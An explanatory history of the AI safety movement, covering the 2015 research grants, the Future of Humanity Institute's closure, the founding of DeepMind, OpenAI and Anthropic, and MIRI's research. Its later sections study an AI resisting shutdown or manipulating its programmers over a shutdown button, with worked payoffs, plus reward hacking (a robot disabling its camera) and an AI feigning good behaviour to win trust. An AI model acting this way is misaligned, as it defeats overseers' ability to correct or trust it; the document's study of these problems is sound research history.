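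The letter did not mention superintelligence or human extinction, or call for new laws or a slowdown in AI development. Someone worried only about faulty self-driving cars could sign it as readily as Bostrom could. Karnofsky, whom the conference helped to persuade, acknowledged that the letter was too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's book.

Musk described the signatories as leading AI researchers "saying that AI safety is important" and promised $10 million for research. His description was fair, but readers who already knew his views could easily conclude that the signatories shared them. The letter's vague wording was still useful because it let researchers study safety without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was.

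### The grants

The Future of Life Institute invited research proposals later that month, planning to spend about $6 million of Musk's money. By the end of March it had received about 300 applications for a total of roughly $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015), and it invited the strongest quarter or so to submit full proposals. On 1 July it announced 37 winners, who were to share about $7 million over up to three years. The institute's later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.

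Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff saw that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its contribution also made it easier to fund short projects. Musk's gift had to pay for $2 million of work in each of three years, so accepting short projects would have left some of the later years' money unused. Open Philanthropy's money did not have this restriction, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their projects over a longer period.

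The projects varied widely. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, mentions three that aimed to have AI systems learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University planned to make AI systems explain their decisions. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American AI association, wanted systems to recognise situations their designers had not anticipated. Other winners studied the economics of AI or human control over autonomous weapons. MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, got a grant to study how to keep the goals of superintelligent systems in line with human values.

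The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy under Bostrom. In total, researchers at his institute received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the money. The programme brought in many newcomers and also paid for a large expansion of a group that had worked on the subject for years.

Open Philanthropy called the programme the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Tegmark told Malay Mail (2015) that it was the first investment in managing AI wisely rather than making it more intelligent. His description was less accurate, because donors to the Singularity Institute had been making such investments, on a much smaller scale, for most of the previous fifteen years.

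Deep learning was somewhat under-represented, although it was the fastest-moving part of AI. Reviewers had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and universities could take no more than 15% for overheads. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the application was long and the likely reward small. Some applicants from leading institutions did withdraw strong proposals, and Open Philanthropy suspected this was part of the reason.

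### What the grants produced

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the programme halfway through. Grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Academics publish papers and attend workshops anyway, so these totals are limited evidence of the programme's effect. The opinions of Open Philanthropy's staff are more informative, though the staff had not studied most of the projects in depth.

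| Projects | Number | Open Philanthropy's opinion in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Most useful for building the field | 4 | Particularly likely to help it grow |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Possibly worth funding directly, and unlikely to have happened without the programme |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Some would probably have happened anyway; unlikely to be worth funding directly |
| Projects by effective altruists | 8 | Somewhat likely to have gone ahead in a similar form anyway |
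| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

The staff had also become more worried that researchers might relabel their existing work as AI safety without changing it. This is a common problem when new money enters a field, and donors find it much harder to tell whether researchers have changed subject than to count their papers.

When Open Philanthropy decided to give, about eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off, so its money came to roughly $150,000 for each extra project. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Some of the eight might have been funded without this money, but only by cutting other projects' grants. Even so, these figures come unusually close to measuring the value of extra funding, and they suggest that the field still had reasonable projects to fund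 in 2015.

The review did not include a count of how many recipients stayed in AI safety. Several well-known ones did, including Russell, whose Berkeley centre opened the following year, and Paul Christiano, Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt. But all four had attended the Puerto Rico conference and were interested in the problem before they received the grants, so their later careers don't show that the grants recruited them.

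*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that Bostrom's institute and MIRI did almost all the work in 2014, whereas more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes by 2016. It credits the grants with the growth in small technical projects that year, but warns that much of the academic money would run out in 2018. A three-year grant could introduce a professor or student to the subject, but they needed other funding to continue.

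The programme may also have influenced government funders. Russell persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals, after an official at the foundation contacted him partly because of the open letter.

### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The success of *Superintelligence* made Bostrom's institute much richer. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak, the institute had around 40 staff. Some of its researchers worked directly on machine learning, including Jan Leike, who later helped develop the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. In 2020, however, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts,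 and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Receiving one small grant took 308 emails, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. A donor offered money to expand the institute's COVID-19 forecasts, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept.

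Oxford gave little public explanation. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). When Ough asked detailed questions, the university replied only that it regularly considered the best structures for its research. Bostrom said the university had told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

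Former staff accepted part of the blame. Sandberg admitted that they had not worked hard enough at their relationship with the faculty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped run the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, he criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough noted that the Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional way, had survived under the same faculty.

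Matters worsened in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. Émile P. Torres, who had found the email, saw it as evidence that eugenics lay behind the institute's ideas. The university suspended and investigated Bostrom, then told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. According to Bostrom, it also said that the email had nothing to do with the institute's closure.

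The institute had needed Oxford's reputation when few people took its subject seriously. By 2024 researchers could study the same questions at AI companies, charities and other universities, so the institute's closure did much less damage to AI safety than it would have ten years earlier.

### Would deep learning have brought acceptance anyway?

Deep learning was transforming AI just as Bostrom finished his book, so their effects are hard to separate. Burden et al. credit both with attracting researchers and money. Pressenza attributed the new interest mainly to the technology, since AI systems had recently passed milestones that experts had thought were decades away.

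In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which Yudkowsky set out the danger from AI. Like *Superintelligence*, it was backed by Bostrom's institute and published by Oxford University Press, but most AI researchers paid it little attention. *Superintelligence* was longer, clearer and entirely about AI, but its readers had also seen neural networks suddenly improve. Without that progress, it might have received little attention too.

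But progress alone had not persuaded AI researchers by 2014. They could easily expect better neural networks to lead only to better products. *Superintelligence* came out nearly two years after the ImageNet result, and Karnofsky had heard that the book still surprised many of them. MIRI had been making similar arguments throughout those two years without much success. Ng, who knew as much about deep learning as almost anybody, still thought the danger too remote to work on.

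So the book and the conference probably led academics to accept AI safety sooner, and deep learning made people more willing to listen. The book and conference can hardly have brought acceptance forward by more than about eight years, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have made the subject hard for universities to ignore. Two or three years seems more likely, since AI kept improving quickly after 2015 and Russell was already in contact with Bostrom's institute before the book appeared.

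## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: safety concerns and the founding of AI companies

The early community wanted AI developers to take the danger seriously, and some people who took it seriously went on to build AI themselves. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading AI developers of 2026, and each had founders who worried about AI before it could do much. Critics conclude that the community sped up the technology it feared. If they are right, the harm could outweigh everything else early donors achieved.

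### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in November 2010. Legg was the closest of the three to the Singularity Institute's circle. He had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and in 2011 he told a LessWrong interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010, a few months before they started DeepMind. According to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, Hassabis met Peter Thiel at the institute's conference and won his backing for the company. Thiel was also one of the institute's largest donors.

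Jaan Tallinn played a smaller part in funding DeepMind than some accounts suggest. In a correction to *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he had missed the first round of investment. His fund joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Tallinn saw no conflict between backing an AI company and worrying about AI. If somebody was going to build AGI, he wanted it to be people who understood the danger. In his 2011 call with Holden Karnofsky, he said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and that he knew of only two to five. He was also delighted that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky.

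Thiel's money probably mattered much more than Tallinn's, because it came when few investors took AGI seriously. Without it, Hassabis might have started later, or with less money, or found another backer. But investors would have become interested before long. A deep learning system won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

Fear of AI played a more direct part in the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public years later, during a lawsuit between the two men. In December 2015 they announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco which they would co-chair. Thiel was again among the backers.

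Musk and Altman explained their plan for OpenAI to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought that many AIs would probably be safer than a few. Altman compared AIs to people, most of whom are good and can together restrain the rest. He argued that if a single AI were vastly more powerful than anything else, nothing could stop it from going wrong or serving a bad owner. OpenAI would therefore make whatever it developed available to everyone.

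The blogger Scott Alexander was appalled by the idea of open AI research. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr Amoral has the advantage unless the best researchers all join Dr Good. Even that doesn't help if Dr Good publishes her methods, because Dr Amoral can download them and skip the testing.

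Alexander stated openly that this argument assumes AI will go from weak to superhuman very quickly and will be hard to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, the main danger is that one company will have too much power, and sharing the technology makes sense. Alexander had also heard from people in the field that competition was already growing. He wondered if OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who saw no other way to keep up with less careful rivals.

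OpenAI soon became much less open. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months, and it sold access to its successor, GPT-3, without releasing the model. Alexander's warning about publishing everything therefore mostly did not apply to OpenAI's later work, but his worry about the race still did, because a well-funded new competitor puts pressure on the others whether or not it shares its methods.

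### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first company teams

Researchers at these companies needed safety problems they could study in the AI systems they had. In June 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, and four co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described such problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it tended to make the discussion speculative.

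Their main example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because going straight through is faster |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it switches off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | Its owner can't check every decision, such as whether an object on the floor is rubbish or a lost phone |
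| Safe exploration | While trying out mopping techniques, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor |

The vase and camera examples show mistakes in the robot's objective. Oversight is a problem even if the objective is right, because whoever judges the results has limited time. In the last two cases, the robot does harm because it is still learning or because it learned in a place unlike the one where it works.

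Readers of Bostrom would have recognised much of this. Like Bostrom's superintelligences, a robot that switches off its camera satisfies its instructions in a way its owner would hate, but a student could build a simple version of the robot and test a remedy. Amodei, who had told Tallinn in 2011 that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to be useful, now had terms that fitted machine learning. The paper included little, however, about the situation the institute feared most, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak so that people will trust it.

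DeepMind and OpenAI both had small safety teams by 2017. That year they published a joint experiment on objectives that are easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as doing a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip.

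Reinforcement learning from human feedback was a real advance on the problem of overseeing AI systems. OpenAI later used it to train language models to follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT popular. Safety research of this kind can therefore also speed up AI development, and it is hard to say whether that effect is larger than the benefit to safety.

The companies' promises to their safety teams were not always as large as they sounded. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new alignment team over four years. A commenter on *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* pointed out that the computing power used to train AI models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, the promised amount would be a tiny share of what it had in 2027:

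20% ÷ 4.2<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.06%

OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained that safety had come second to new products, and moved to Anthropic.

### Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI from the inside. *OpenAI general support* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

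OpenAI originally asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed this broader arrangement and said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money. It reasoned that AI safety would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, in which case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that only worked on reducing risks. Its staff also thought it was very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so they preferred a close relationship with an important laboratory to any particular line of research.

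The grant was about four times as large as Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to the Future of Life Institute, Berkeley and MIRI combined. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that OpenAI did not need the money and mainly gained the approval of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI, which lets readers allow for them but doesn't make its judgement independent. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both by then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

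Critics later argued that the grant had helped OpenAI succeed. One commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had gone through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, saw "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. OpenAI was already running when the grant was made. More likely, it would have looked for investors a little before 2019, or its other donors would have given more.

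Another commenter replied that money could still have mattered, because research at the frontier is partly luck. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. The chance of at least one success in *n* experiments is:

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

On these made-up odds, a laboratory with only $30 million has a 26% chance. But OpenAI's donors gave it roughly $130 million before it took investors' money, and the last $30 million of that raises its chance from 63% to 73%. This is a sizeable effect, but it assumes that nobody else would have provided the money. The first commenter thought somebody would have. As a board member of an AI company called Vicarious, the commenter had seen investors fund pure research on the basis of a good story and modest progress.

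The effect of the board seat is even harder to establish. The commenter who had talked to Karnofsky said that he made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. That is a vague result for a grant whose main purpose was influence. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who joined it that year, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. By then, even a majority of the board could not control the company. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

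### Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. They included Olah, Daniela Amodei and Dario Amodei, who became chief executive. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, the founders said they wanted to build a company around safety from the beginning. They also believed that they could not lead on safety through theory alone and had to build advanced AI models themselves.

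The AI safety community funded Anthropic's start. Anthropic announced its first funding round, $124 million led by Tallinn, in May 2021. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy. A year later Anthropic raised $580 million, mostly from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. Google and Amazon became major investors only after ChatGPT had made the business case obvious. Anthropic's founders had led some of OpenAI's most important work and could probably have found ordinary investors in 2021, though perhaps not ones who would accept a company that put safety first.

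### The charge that the community sped up AI

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was well outside mainstream opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew first-hand why he had started OpenAI, though he may have enjoyed saying this about a man who wanted the company to stop. His claim about DeepMind also fits the story of the Summit.

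The critics point to more than Yudkowsky's influence. People who worried about AI gave DeepMind and Anthropic money before most investors would have. OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google, and Anthropic's wanted a safer company than OpenAI, so Google soon had two strong new competitors. Concern about AI also attracted talented people to the field, because anyone persuaded that AGI could destroy the world also believes that it is possible and enormously important. Amodei had a reputation for safety research when he joined OpenAI. He then led its work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that showed how much AI improves when developers make it larger.

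A company that takes the danger seriously may also make AI development more acceptable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees were sincere, but said that by building AI anyway they made it "okay for anybody to build AI". His opponent, the video maker Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but still wished nobody were heading towards superintelligence.

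Karnofsky has accepted that faster progress is bad, other things equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. Altman disagreed. He thought it safer to start early and improve gradually than to start late, when developers would have much more computing power and AI might advance in a sudden jump. His defence is weaker because OpenAI also did so much to increase spending on computers.

### Would it have happened anyway?

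Much of modern AI came from people with no connection to the AI safety community, so somebody would have built powerful language models eventually without it. Google started its own deep learning group in 2011, and Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013. Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017. The chips that made large networks practical had been developed for video games.

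But somebody also had to risk a lot of money on making language models bigger. Google had the inventors of the transformer and far more computers than OpenAI, yet OpenAI was first to train a model as large as GPT-3, in 2020. By the summer of 2021, Huawei in China and AI21 in Israel had trained models of similar size. Both had seen GPT-3 work before they finished, so the gap of about a year doesn't show how long they would have taken without an example to copy.

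Better evidence probably exists in company files. Budget requests at Google from 2018 and 2019 would show whether anyone there planned a model of that size, and when. OpenAI brought such a model forward by about a year if Google had scheduled one for 2021, and by more if Google's managers had repeatedly refused to pay for one. If DeepMind had offers from other investors in 2010, it could have started without Thiel. To judge the effect on talent, one would need to ask the researchers behind the main advances whether they would have worked on AI anyway, and preferably check their answers against letters or job applications from the time, since people's memories of their motives change.

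All of this could rule out the extreme answers, though it wouldn't give an exact figure. From what is public, an effect of one to a few years seems more likely than no effect or one of a decade. A ten-year effect is hard to believe because large companies had been spending heavily on deep learning since 2012. No effect is almost as hard to believe, given OpenAI's lead with GPT-3 and the rush to compete after ChatGPT. Only part of the effect can be attributed to the early community, because some of the founders might have started AI companies for other reasons.

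### Did the founders' worries change how they behaved?

Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that the danger from AI depends greatly on who builds it and how. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and leaving it to authoritarian governments. In this plan, which he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic succeeds commercially while being careful, and other companies have to copy it.

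In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way this works. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, but one public example fits. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous AI capabilities, and by the following May OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable policies. Governments and outside researchers were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic wasn't the only influence.

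Restraint by one company can also achieve very little. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI then started one by releasing ChatGPT that November.

Amodei admits that his plan works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead "accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate, so this seems a poor trade to him. He also noted that Amodei concedes a company can still raise other companies' standards from second place.

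### "Not a safe AI company"

The argument became a public fight in November 2026. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco charity, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* with many prominent signatories. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees.

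Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* sets out the grounds for doubting Anthropic's safety. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Its filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and by September Claude was reportedly writing more than 90% of the company's code. The Center for AI Safety also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. In *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Max Tegmark, who had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but were "pedal to the metal" in private.

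Many of the signatories came from the early community or the research it had funded. Besides Tegmark, they included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Tom Dietterich, who had won one of the 2015 grants; and the director of the Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy had funded. Others were Émile P. Torres, one of the community's harshest critics; Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development; and founders of other AI companies, some of whom might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered. People who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can agree that a company is being hypocritical, so the breadth of the list is weak evidence about the danger. The signatures of people who had spent years on AI safety are stronger evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) makes the same complaint about the gap between the company's image and its conduct.

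Some Anthropic employees also dissented. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, two current employees publicly agreed with his warning, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

The stock market listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. That day, Amodei said an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion. A trust meant to protect the company's mission can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, but the founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. What happened at OpenAI in 2023 is good reason to doubt that the trust would win a serious dispute.

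On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes the delay as substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new model to help develop more capable ones.

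In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much these steps would delay advanced AI. He used a model from his group, the AI Futures Project, of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. If Anthropic keeps up the 14-day wait, it postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

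Amodei has proposed a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, this would cause a delay of about two months for automated research and up to five for office work. Lifland welcomed the idea but wanted much more. Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes that AI can be built safely. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants American companies to pause research now while their government tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

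## MIRI's research after 2013, and how early ideas fared against later AI systems

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, turned to full-time research in 2013. No AI was then capable enough to test its ideas on, so it worked mainly with mathematics, whereas companies such as OpenAI can test safety ideas on the AI systems they build. How MIRI's research turned out is the most direct evidence on whether Karnofsky was right to doubt that anyone could do useful work so early.

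### The agent foundations programme

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a year before Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director. They used "agent" to mean any system that chooses actions to achieve something, and they wanted to know what would justify trusting an agent that had become smarter than its makers.

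Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why theory should come first. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a chess position, unlike a sum, does not determine the next step. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by following every possible sequence of moves to its end. No computer can finish that search, but programmers can use the definition of perfect play to judge their shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of ideal behaviour for an agent in the real world.

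MIRI's researchers chose problems that few others were studying and that nobody could safely leave to a later AI. This was a response to Karnofsky's argument that researchers would eventually have much faster ways of doing the same work. If an AI has reason to deceive its programmers, they can hardly trust it to work out how to prevent deception. The response is weaker for pure mathematics, because people can check a proof even if an AI wrote it.

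One problem was how an AI could trust a successor that it designs. The AI can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could predict all those choices, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It needs a general reason for trust, and the obvious one is that the successor reasons the same way it does, and that this way of reasoning is sound. But Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So an AI that relied on formal proof could not prove that its own reasoning, or a successor's identical reasoning, was free of contradictions. MIRI found partial solutions for simplified cases.

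Another problem was reasoning under logical uncertainty. If a box contains a complicated machine that drops a ball from one of two chutes, standard probability theory can handle uncertainty about which machine it is. But the theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner may have the machine's complete design but no time to work through it. An AI is in this position whenever it predicts the effects of a plan or a piece of software, so MIRI looked for sensible ways to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2016 its researchers found one, which they called logical induction.

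The work on decisions began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose an AI plays against an exact copy of itself. The usual method is to hold the other player's choice fixed and pick the action that gives the better result, which is always betrayal. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same choice, so the AI does better by cooperating. MIRI wanted a theory that gives the right answer in this case, and also when the other player is only similar to the AI or good at predicting it. Soares and Fallenstein pointed to progress with programs that read each other's code and cooperate based on what they can prove about each other, without letting a hostile program exploit them.

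### Why an agent might resist being switched off

The easiest of MIRI's research problems to understand is how to make an AI accept correction. An AI that cares only about completing a task has reason to keep running, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't complete the task once it is off. It also has reason to stop its programmers from giving it a new goal, just as Gandhi, in Yudkowsky's example, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people.

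In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether programmers could remove an AI's reasons to resist correction. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Their test case was an AI with a shutdown button. The AI earns points for its task if nobody presses the button and points for shutting down if somebody does.

Suppose the task is worth 100 points and there is a 40% chance that the programmers will press the button. For five points' worth of effort, the AI can make sure that they don't, perhaps by misleading them. For the same effort it can make sure that they do. If *c* is the reward for shutting down, leaving the button alone is worth, on average:

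0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × *c*

The best choice depends on *c*.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | **95** | −5 |
| 100 | **100** | 95 | 95 |
| 200 | 140 | 95 | **195** |

If an AI's reward for shutting down is too small, it tries to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and if the reward is too large, it tries to get somebody to press the button, for example by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise for any task if the AI has suitable ways of influencing its programmers.

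In the middle row, the AI has no reason to interfere because it gets 100 points either way. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a co-author, had proposed making AIs indifferent in this way. But if the AI discovers that its task is worth 150 points, preventing a press becomes the best choice again, so the reward for a press has to keep changing with the AI's expectations. An indifferent AI also has no reason to repair a broken button, which the paper says a corrigible AI should do.

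Soares and colleagues rejected two other remedies. The first, penalising deception, would lead a clever AI to look for ways to influence people that did not meet the programmers' definition of deception. They compared this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The second, making the AI unsure of its goal so that it has to learn from people, would help only if the programmers had described the learning process correctly. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study which drugs satisfied them most, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. They did not find a design that met all the paper's requirements.

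Other researchers took up the shutdown problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines AIs that learn what people value and obey a shutdown command because the command is evidence about those values. It shows that a programming error in how the AI represents values can remove its reason to obey. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) instead defends building AIs that want to be shut down, and argues that they need not manipulate people into shutting them down. Early theory clearly started a line of research here. But the proofs are about an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score, and it is debatable how closely any AI in use today resembles one.

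### Outside reviews

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research unusually hard to judge, because it did not belong to any one academic subject. Before deciding on a grant in 2016, it organised a detailed review of five results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months. The selection favoured work by newer staff, so that reviewers could see what another recruit might contribute. Four of the five were about logical uncertainty.

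Four of the results existed as papers. Each paper had two readers from among Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer who had earlier worked on AI safety at Oxford, spent about 100 hours studying how the research was supposed to make AI safer. The staff and advisers then discussed everything at a day-long meeting.

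The advisers judged most of the work difficult but unimpressive. One reviewer made an exception for a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the five results together to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, so 18 months at that rate would cost about $2.5 million. The research was expensive, even allowing for the work that reviewers did not see.

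The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. That now looks like the most important point in the review, because deep learning has made AI far more capable in ten years.

The review had weaknesses. MIRI had predicted that reviewers with so little time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, their reaction is poor evidence against the research, but donors had no good way to check MIRI's own opinion of it either. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. The outside reviewers never saw the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not finished writing it up and wanted it kept confidential.

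Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, viewed MIRI more favourably than the official verdict might suggest. In a fundraising post that winter, MIRI listed both among the people who had recently endorsed it as a good place to donate. MIRI could also explain much better than in 2011 what it would do with more money. Soares told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones, and that he would put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open problems.

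Logical induction helped MIRI win a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy the next year. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had reviewed the work very positively, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was a real chance that the research would prove extremely valuable, partly because nobody else was doing anything similar. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement.

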